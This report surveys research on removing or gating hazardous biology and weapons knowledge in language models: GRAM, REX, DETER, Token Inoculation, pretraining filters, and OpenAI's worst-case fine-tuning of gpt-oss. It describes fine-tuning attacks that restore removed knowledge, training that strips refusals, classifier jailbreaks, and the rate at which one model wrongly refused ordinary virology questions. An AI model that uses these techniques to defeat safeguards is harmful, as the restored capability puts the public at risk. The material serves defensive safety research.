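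Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended it to several subjects at once with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer has a large core that is always active and a small added module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the core and any modules that are switched on.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Letting the core learn more would improve the full model's knowledge of virology but make that knowledge harder to separate. When the text is general, the core learns from it, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the core learns to work with or without an active module.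 To produce a model without virology knowledge, the developer switches off or deletes the virology module.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised private codebase. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on separately filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM nearly matched all five with a single training run and a fifth of the compute. Four modules can in principle yield 16 combinations.

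They also tested resistance to a modest attack by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. The attack mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be maximally uncertain on text about the subject to be removed. A larger attack would presumably recover some of the knowledge from GRAM and filtered models too.

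GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when the team labelled only half the training data. A filtered model still learns from unlabelled virology documents. GRAM trains on them with every module active, and the virology module seems to absorb much of their content because it already specialises in the subject. The filtered model performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the full compute, compared with 60% for GRAM. This advantage matters for weapons knowledge because classifiers are bound to miss some documents, but if a classifier missed an entire subfield, a module would have nothing to specialise in.

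A simpler design did nearly as well as GRAM. The developer trains the model on filtered data, then teaches each removed subject to a small add-on (a LoRA adapter), leaving the main model unchanged. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters lost quality when several were active at once. Both methods' results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had one run each. Roland and colleagues do not know how later training stages would affect the separation, and they warn that GRAM would complicate a production system in ways developers may want to avoid.

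#### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, is meant to achieve a similar separation in an existing model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX copies the experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

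On Qwen3.5, this method lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%. Restoring the deleted experts raised it to 80.8%, so the knowledge was in them, and the developer could serve the model with or without them. General knowledge scores fell by about five points, mostly in biology and health.

REX depends on RMU more than its label, "architectural-level" control, suggests. On Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered biology accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%.

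Jin and colleagues also report that REX survives fine-tuning far better than RMU, with Qwen3.5 rising only to 42.8% after the same 250 million tokens. But they fine-tuned the REX model with the hazardous experts attached and then removed them again, so the experts could absorb whatever the training revived. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the reduced model does not have the experts. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well the public version would resist fine-tuning by others.

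### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi combine document filtering with active suppression, again using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their method, DETER, removes medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of them. This step adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions of medical text worse.

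Gradient ascent, which has a bad reputation as an unlearning method, did much less damage during pretraining than after it. When Jin and colleagues applied it to the finished Qwen3.5, it cut WMDP biology accuracy to chance but also cut MMLU accuracy from 82.4% to 28.1%, leaving the model useless. It may have done less damage during pretraining because ordinary training kept rebuilding the useful abilities between the suppression steps.

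Glarou and Jaggi trained models with about 1 billion parameters and measured how much medical text it took to make each one predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. In the table, a larger rise in loss means that the model gives the correct answers less probability relative to an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical text needed to recover | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions |
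|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million tokens | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Before any attack, the RMU model scored lowest on medicine, but it then recovered almost as quickly as the model with filtering alone. Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering and 14 times as much as undoing RMU, and DETER harmed performance in biology less than RMU did. A model's initial score on the removed subject therefore seems to be a poor guide to how easily the knowledge can be restored.

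The same pattern appeared in DETER. The training algorithm keeps a running record of past adjustments, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for learning and suppression. When they merged the two in smaller models, medical loss rose sharply, but nearly all of the increase disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Merging the records also made the models much worse at biology.

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size. Restoring the suppressed knowledge took 3 times as much text as with filtering at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at 1 billion. DETER used gentler suppression at the largest size, so that result is not strictly comparable with the others. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made the knowledge somewhat harder to restore in a mid-sized model, but did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology.

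In absolute terms, all these safeguards were weak. Undoing DETER took only 0.01% as much text as pretraining, and on medical exam questions its lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack. Each model was also pretrained only once. The DETER results are good evidence that suppression can add protection to filtering, but it is unknown whether DETER would slow a capable attacker working on a frontier model.

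Classifier mistakes could also do more harm here than with filtering alone. If a classifier wrongly flags a document, developers can end up removing it from the training text and then using it as an example of what the model should get wrong.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Lee and colleagues, at the South Korean company NAVER, argue against removing hazardous knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, leaves the knowledge in the model and ties it to a special marker. They continue pretraining on biology papers with the marker placed before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to give hazardous answers when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company running the model never inserts the marker for public users, so they get refusals.

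On Qwen2.5-14B, Token Inoculation lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The average of three general-knowledge and biology scores fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training reduced WMDP biology accuracy further, to 1.9%, but it also lowered the average to 47.9% because the model refused so many harmless questions. RMU came closer to Token Inoculation, with 22.9% on WMDP biology and an average of 72.7%. The model trained with Token Inoculation still refused too often, declining 30% of ordinary virology questions when the answer options were removed.

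Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more precisely when it has the hazardous knowledge it is refusing to share. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at distinguishing hazardous questions from harmless ones, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs).

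Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, but the two models had to make different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's model had to tell medical questions from everyday requests, which a model may manage simply because medicine is unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues' model had to tell dangerous virology from ordinary virology, which plausibly takes some knowledge of both.

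Token Inoculation offers no protection once the weights are public, and Lee and colleagues say they did not design it to protect against people who have the weights. The model still contains the knowledge, and the marker restricts access to it only while the company controls the model's input. Anyone running a private copy, whether downloaded or stolen, controls all of its input and can also retrain it.

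### Unlearning in shipped models

The unlearning results above come from research experiments and do not show whether any frontier developer has released a model with hazardous knowledge unlearned. Li and colleagues, for instance, worked on models that other organisations had already released. Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering out dual-use information is widely used in production models, citing the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, but they discuss unlearning only as a research technique.

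If a developer claims to have unlearned weapons knowledge, the useful evidence would be the model's scores after ordinary fine-tuning and after a deliberate attack, its free-form answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and its results in neighbouring subjects such as virology. The name of the method and a low WMDP score are not enough to judge the claim.

### What would lead a developer to each method

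RMU suits a company that hosts its own model, has already trained it and wants another barrier against jailbreaks soon. It is quick, and the company can repeat it after each round of fine-tuning or when its definition of hazardous knowledge changes. Knowledge that RMU hides rather than removes is a smaller problem when users can't access the weights. If the company's main worry is that its model refuses too many requests from legitimate biologists, Token Inoculation looks more attractive, provided the company can keep the weights secure.

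A developer planning an open release needs the hazardous knowledge to be missing from the files it publishes, and has to decide this before pretraining. Filtering has a stronger record than suppression. Adding suppression to filtering makes sense for a developer willing to test it first at a larger scale, because it requires few extra training steps and reuses documents the filter has already found.

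GRAM is worth its complexity when a developer wants to give several groups of customers different knowledge, or doubts that its classifier will catch everything. With only one restricted subject, a filtered model plus an adapter is easier to build. A developer that already has a mixture-of-experts model and cannot afford to retrain it could try REX, but should test the reduced model itself against attacks before publishing it. With any of these designs, the safety of a public release depends on the developer keeping the withheld module, adapter or experts secure, since anyone who stole them could reattach them.

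## Testing whether a capability is gone and what it costs to restore

Models treated with RMU scored near chance on WMDP, then regained much of the lost knowledge after unrelated training, so one low score does not show that a capability is gone. A developer who claims it is gone needs to run four tests.

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
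| Unaided knowledge | Asks about the forget domain without giving the model documents or tools | The model does not readily produce the knowledge | Whether the knowledge is missing or hidden |
| Knowledge with documents or search | Asks again, with relevant text supplied | The model does not turn supplied text into answers | Whether that survives retraining |
| Knowledge after adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains the model on forget-domain text, then asks again | Restoring the knowledge takes more than this attack | Longer attacks, better methods and better data |
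| Losses elsewhere | Tests the retain domain, above all the subjects closest to the forget domain | The measure spared the subjects tested | Subjects that nobody tested |

*Deep Ignorance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, ran a version of all four. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filter. The strong filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the final-phase text. The weak filter did the same for the main corpus, but in the final phase it removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also judged hazardous, about 5%. Running both filtering stages over all the training text, about 500 million documents, added 0.83% to the compute for training one model.

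The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions, so even that model is weak by commercial standards. The team used the rest of its budget to train additional filtered versions.

### What the model knows unaided

Many WMDP questions can be answered from the multiple-choice options alone. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology section, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Deep Ignorance* reports that three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options.

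The team made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The second is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The table gives accuracy in percent.

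| Model | WMDP biology, harder multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored near chance on the cloze test but not on the harder multiple-choice questions, where the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points, the strongly filtered one by 10 and the weakly filtered one by 9. Filtering therefore removed all the measurable knowledge according to the cloze test, but only about half according to the multiple-choice questions.

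Some of the remaining margin probably reflects test-taking skill. The team dropped only the questions that all three models could guess, so the test still includes questions that one or two could guess. General biology knowledge, which the filter was meant to leave intact, also helps a model rule out wrong options.

A filtered model might also score poorly because the filter removed many exam-like documents, leaving the model with less practice in the format. To check this, the team gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after applying the keyword filter to them. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model's lower score most likely reflects a lack of knowledge.

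Refusals can make this test worthless, so testers who want to measure knowledge need a version of the model that answers. OpenAI's released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version that OpenAI had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, scored above the human expert baseline.

### Why exam scores are weak evidence of practical help

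People worry that a model might help someone cause harm, but its ability to answer exam questions is only loosely related to that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial so far of whether language models help novices with complex tasks in a physical laboratory. The results did not match what benchmark scores had suggested, and participants who used the models more did not perform better. One possible reason for the mismatch is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a procedure and rarely write down.

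Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biosecurity-related tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

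A model with a high WMDP score can therefore have a large effect on some tasks and little effect on others. Likewise, a filter that lowers WMDP accuracy by eight points might remove most of the help a novice could get, or hardly any of it. Both studies compared people who had a model with people who didn't. To learn how a filter affects safety, researchers would have to compare novices using a filtered model with novices using an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

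### What the model can do with documents

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models lacked the facts themselves, but they did well when the abstract was in the prompt because they could still read and understand it.

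Filtering cannot prevent this failure, because a useful model has to be able to use unfamiliar text in a prompt. It is less clear how much this matters. The team points out that someone who can connect a model to a search tool can also search without the model, which limits what the model adds. That is a fair point about questions that a single abstract can answer, but it is much less reassuring about a capable model that can search for fifty papers, identify which ones conflict and assemble a procedure from them. A base model with 6.9 billion parameters is too weak to test that second case.

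The team then combined filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. They also resisted prompts containing worked examples, and direct interference with their activations, better than models with filtering alone. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

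Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the team fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' WMDP scores did not change. Users of a publicly released model may therefore unintentionally remove circuit breaking, which stops the model from using supplied documents. Combining filtering with circuit breaking, like using RMU, makes more sense for a company that hosts its own model.

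The findings on filtering also don't carry over to every kind of unwanted behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

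### What the model can do after fine-tuning

For the third test, the team fine-tuned its models on the hazardous papers that WMDP's developers had collected, in two passes totaling 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens. Ten earlier studies had tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters, and the longest attack in each ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the team's 10,000-step attack better than any model protected only by circuit breaking, by more than a factor of ten according to the team.

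"Resistant up to 10,000 steps" means that the safeguard held for the 10,000 steps the team tested. It might hold for longer, and a better attack might break it in far fewer steps. The team calls its results a lower bound on what an attacker could extract.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the same filtered and unfiltered models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse depending on the test setup, though their runs were short and they repeated each only three times. The strength of a tamper-resistance claim therefore depends on the variety of attacks used to test it.

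There is no agreed set of attacks for these tests. *TamperBench* (2026) is a public toolkit created because studies used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and found that defences added after pretraining mostly failed. Reporting the worst result from a standard set of attacks shows much more than reporting that a model survived one attack the developer chose.

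### Fifty dollars

Maiwald and colleagues estimated in October 2026 that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. *Deep Ignorance* reported that its attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that this time covered all four runs and that renting a chip costs $5 an hour, and they estimated that a single run that adjusts every weight takes close to 10 chip-hours.

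The figure is consistent with the computing time used for pretraining. Each of the 6.9B models took 15,632 hours on the slightly older H100 chip to process 550 billion tokens. At that speed, 305 million tokens would take just under 9 hours.

The two groups describe the result differently. *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as still resistant when the attack ends, whereas Maiwald and colleagues write that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The $50 figure is a reliable price for the attack, but whether the attack restores everything the filter removed depends on the test used to measure recovery.

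Filtering is far more resistant to attack than other safeguards, but it is still cheap to undo. If 10,000 steps cost $50, then the few hundred steps that can undo unlearning cost a dollar or two. Filtering therefore makes the attack about thirty times more expensive, but most people can still afford $50. Larger models would be somewhat better protected, because the compute for each token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. The same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000 if it needed the same amount of text, which is still little for anyone with a serious plan to build a weapon.

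*Deep Ignorance* concedes most of this, stating that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more, and that the extra steps cost very little.

#### What the attacker still needs

The team expects good data to be the main obstacle. Its attack used a collection of papers that experts had already identified as hazardous. Developing WMDP, including this collection and the questions, cost more than $200,000, and researchers must apply for access to the biology papers. The team guesses that an attacker starting from nothing might spend tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. WMDP is also a deliberately mild stand-in for dangerous material, which would be harder to collect. Researchers have not measured how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data, so nobody knows how good the collection has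 to be.

Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the $50 estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining data, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. For the protein models in their own study, most of the relevant data is public, which largely removes the difficulty of obtaining it.

An attacker who has gathered the right papers can also read them, so the restored model helps mainly by explaining and connecting what they contain. An expert may gain little from that. A novice would gain more but is much less likely to know which papers to collect.

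This protection weakens if one person restores the knowledge and another misuses it. A skilled group could do the work once and publish the result, and later users would pay nothing and need no special data. People have already published versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse. The group need not mean any harm. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model for its own research and then releases the weights.

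#### Recovery depends on the yardstick

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing document filtering took about 100,000 tokens of medical text. *Deep Ignorance* reports using roughly 3,000 times as many tokens without breaking the safeguard. The two studies used models of different sizes and subjects of different breadth, but their different definitions of recovery probably explain more of the difference in results.

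Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical papers, and for each model they used whichever training settings restored that ability fastest, as a real attacker would. Judging by the average length of the papers in *Deep Ignorance*, 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers, which is too few to learn medicine from. Much of the quick recovery must therefore come from the model getting used to how medical papers are written, or from medical knowledge it had already picked up from the text the filter left in.

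A test of specific facts would show slower recovery and is closer to what matters for weapons. A measure of how hard a capability is to restore is therefore meaningful only alongside the test that defined recovery, the text the attacker used and the effort spent tuning the attack.

### What the model has lost elsewhere

In *Deep Ignorance*, the strongly filtered model's average score on general tests fell by half a point, and the weakly filtered model's rose by nearly two points, mostly because of one language test. These differences are small and inconsistent, so filtering appears to have had no clear effect on general ability.

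General tests are a poor way to detect damage, though. A filter aimed at virology will hardly affect a model's answers about law or history, which make up a large part of a broad exam like MMLU. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes this criticism of unlearning research and introduces WMDP++, which adds expert-level questions that are safe but close to the removed topic. A model can do badly on these questions while its overall MMLU score stays high.

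*Deep Ignorance* tested harmless biology knowledge with school and college questions, leaving out MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections because they overlap too much with WMDP. That makes sense for separating harmful from harmless knowledge, but it means the study did not measure harmless knowledge in the fields where a filter is most likely to do damage. The team also warns that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss. A hospital or vaccine company deciding whether to use a filtered model would want to test it on questions from its own work, preferably alongside an unfiltered model.

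### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Deep Ignorance* tested a safeguard on research models. In 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of a much more capable model, gpt-oss-120b, whose pretraining data it had filtered for hazardous biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model.

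OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. That budget is at least 20,000 times the cost of the $50 run. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using its best reinforcement-learning methods. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

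The comparison models were a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse biology questions, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A modified gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 would presumably be below that level too.

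In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four evaluations and scored lower on the others. It was good at answering written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four other tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

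Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks, every model failed every exercise unless it got hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which training on hacking did not fix.

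OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models in the study, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But it also used simple tools and a fairly small amount of specialist data, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one looks like only a small step beyond the last.

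#### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the method before the release. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. They included better training data for one protocol test, clearer assumptions about the attacker, and separate figures for questions the model refused and questions it could not answer. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considers one more partly addressed.

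The last request was for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. This matters a great deal for the study's conclusion, because outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but have to take OpenAI's word for where o3 stands relative to the threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations.

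The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over its published account. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between a confidential draft and the published paper. The review is good evidence that competent outsiders improved the experiment, but it is not an independent finding that the model was safe.

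### Why the gpt-oss study cannot show what the filter did

OpenAI's experiment tested how dangerous the model could become, which was the question OpenAI needed to answer. Determining whether filtering helped requires four measurements.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | A | B |
| Unfiltered twin | C | D |

C − A is how much capability the filter removed, and D − B is how much of that protection remains after the same attack on both models. The effort needed to restore the capability is the amount of training that brings the filtered model from A to C. *Deep Ignorance* reports all four measurements. OpenAI has only A and B, because it did not train an otherwise identical version of gpt-oss without filtering.

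The published results don't show whether the filter helped keep the modified gpt-oss below o3. Suppose the modified model scores 60 on a biology test and o3 scores 65. If an otherwise identical model trained without the filter would also have scored 60 after the same attack, the filter contributed nothing. If it would have scored 75, the filter is the only reason gpt-oss stayed below o3.

Besides filtering hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. It did not make this reduction for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. Wallace and colleagues trained o4-mini not to refuse and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. The team inferred that the halving had little effect, and suggested that an attacker might therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text.

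This is weak evidence for either conclusion. OpenAI developed the two models separately, so gpt-oss might have had some other advantage in biology that made up for the missing text. The comparison also concerns halving general biology text, not filtering out hazardous documents.

Continuing pretraining on the removed documents would have tested the filter most directly. OpenAI had those documents, but Wallace and colleagues list this attack only as something that might have produced further gains. A developer that runs it before release learns how much training someone with ideal data would need to restore the capability, though the developer still needs a matching model trained on unfiltered data to know when recovery is complete.

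A full-size twin is expensive because the developer pays for pretraining twice. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about five days to train on 128 chips, a tiny fraction of the computing a leading model needs. A developer can instead train several smaller pairs, measure how the filter's effect and the effort needed to restore the capability change with size, and extrapolate to the model being released. The extrapolation could be wrong, especially if larger models are better at working out dangerous facts from harmless ones, but publishing it would let outsiders check it.

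## Chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge: which developers filter and which declined

OpenAI filtered CBRN text out of the pretraining data of at least two models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss. Anthropic looked into filtering out text about chemical and biological weapons and decided not to rely on it. Thinking Machines, a newer US company that publishes its models' weights, treats filtering as an open research question. Other developers often describe their filters too generally to show whether the filters targeted text about weapons.

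| Developer and model | Access | What the developer has said about its pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Open weights | Used GPT-4o's CBRN filters and roughly halved several biology datasets |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Closed | Reduced personal information and screened out harmful or sensitive content, with sexual material as the example |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Closed | "Filtered for quality and safety" |
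| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) to Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Closed | Used cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification" |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Open weights | Is researching whether data curation can reduce dangerous capabilities |
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | Open weights | Filtered to reduce unsafe output and remove personal and other sensitive data |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Open weights | Removed sites likely to hold unsafe content, much personal data or adult material |

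### OpenAI names its filter but gives few details

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the clearest statement from any of these developers. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. Reusing a filter saves work but also carries over its gaps. The card contains no definition of hazardous text and no figures for how much the filter removed or missed.

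Wallace and colleagues report the halving of the biology datasets in their research paper, but the card's account of the training data omits it. Halving is a much weaker measure than filtering, because a fact that appears in ten papers will usually remain in the data after five are removed. Wallace and colleagues saw no sign that halving the datasets had a substantial effect.

Despite both measures, gpt-oss does well on biology tests. OpenAI ran gpt-oss and several other models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, and every model beat the average human score of 40%. Versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained not to refuse could also put together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The filter may still have worked, because the gpt-oss models could browse the web in the second test and may have looked up what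 it had removed. But anyone can connect gpt-oss to a search tool, so the result with browsing is the one that matters for misuse.

The filter did no obvious damage to gpt-oss-120b's medical ability. The model nearly matched OpenAI's closed model o3 on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. But a filter that removed very little would have produced the same result.

OpenAI could have learned much more by training a second version of the smaller gpt-oss model, identical except for unfiltered data. Training the 120b model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and the 20b model took almost ten times less. A second 20b model would therefore have added only about a tenth to the chip time OpenAI spent on the two models.

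OpenAI's descriptions of its newer closed models are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days after the gpt-oss card, mentions training data filters for personal information and for "harmful or sensitive content". Its only example of the latter is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor, even though OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. For its 2026 model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes text "filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI may well still use CBRN filters on these models, but these descriptions don't show whether it does.

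In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI attributes this kind of secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. These are understandable reasons not to list what a training corpus contains, but much weaker reasons to withhold the share of documents a CBRN filter removed or how often it caught hazardous text in tests.

### Anthropic relies on classifiers

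Anthropic has published one encouraging filtering experiment, in which Chen and colleagues cut a model's margin over guessing on WMDP questions by a third. Its descriptions of how it trained Claude do not mention a CBRN filter. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic refers to several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", and it used almost the same sentence for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. "Classification" could refer to a CBRN classifier, a spam filter or something else.

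A commenter in an online discussion has claimed that Anthropic filtered some CBRN text out of Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below a risk threshold, but could not show that the filtering had worked. The claim may be true, but Anthropic's account of the training data does not confirm it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which cover the stricter safeguards Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, do not list data filtering among the deployment measures.

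Those safeguards rely mainly on input and output classifiers. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on one chemical-weapons question, but only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four spent an average of 50 hours on the challenge. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to get past.

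Anthropic can also train a new classifier against a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though putting it into service can take days. In one test, such retraining reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but increased false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A developer that found a similar gap in a pretraining filter would have to train a new model.

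The classifiers protect only the copies of a model that Anthropic controls. Anthropic designed the accompanying security measures to stop thieves other than states, so a state might still steal the weights and run them without classifiers. By October 2026, Anthropic was treating even Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as able to substantially help people with only basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The "automated filters" it lists among that model's safeguards are classifiers that block requests for such help, not filters on training data.

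### The exchange between Jerry Wei and Kyle O'Brien

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company did not think pretraining filtering was the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied publicly, speaking for himself and not for the organisations behind that study.

Wei began by acknowledging the main advantage of filtering, that a developer would have much less to fear from jailbreaks and stolen weights if its model knew little about a dangerous subject. The disagreement is about whether a developer can achieve this without unacceptable drawbacks.

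#### Narrow filters may remove too little

Anthropic found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively little effect on its models' abilities in those fields, though Wei gave no figures. The effect may have been small because much of the ability comes from ordinary chemistry and biology, which a narrow filter leaves in place.

O'Brien replied that outsiders could not judge this without knowing what Anthropic had done. A simple list of banned words would be a much weaker test than a pipeline with several stages. The result also depends on whether Anthropic used textbook-style questions or longer practical tasks designed by experts. O'Brien asked whether the company had run the experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

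These details matter a great deal, as the failure of Chen and colleagues' two-step filter showed.

O'Brien also cited *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to random guessing on WMDP with no notable loss in general biology. That is a fair description of the cloze test, but on the harder multiple-choice test the filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and in Anthropic's published experiment it kept two-thirds. People could reasonably call results like these either a small effect or promising, depending partly on whether they need a model to fall below a risk threshold or want to know whether the method works at all.

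#### Broad filters may damage science

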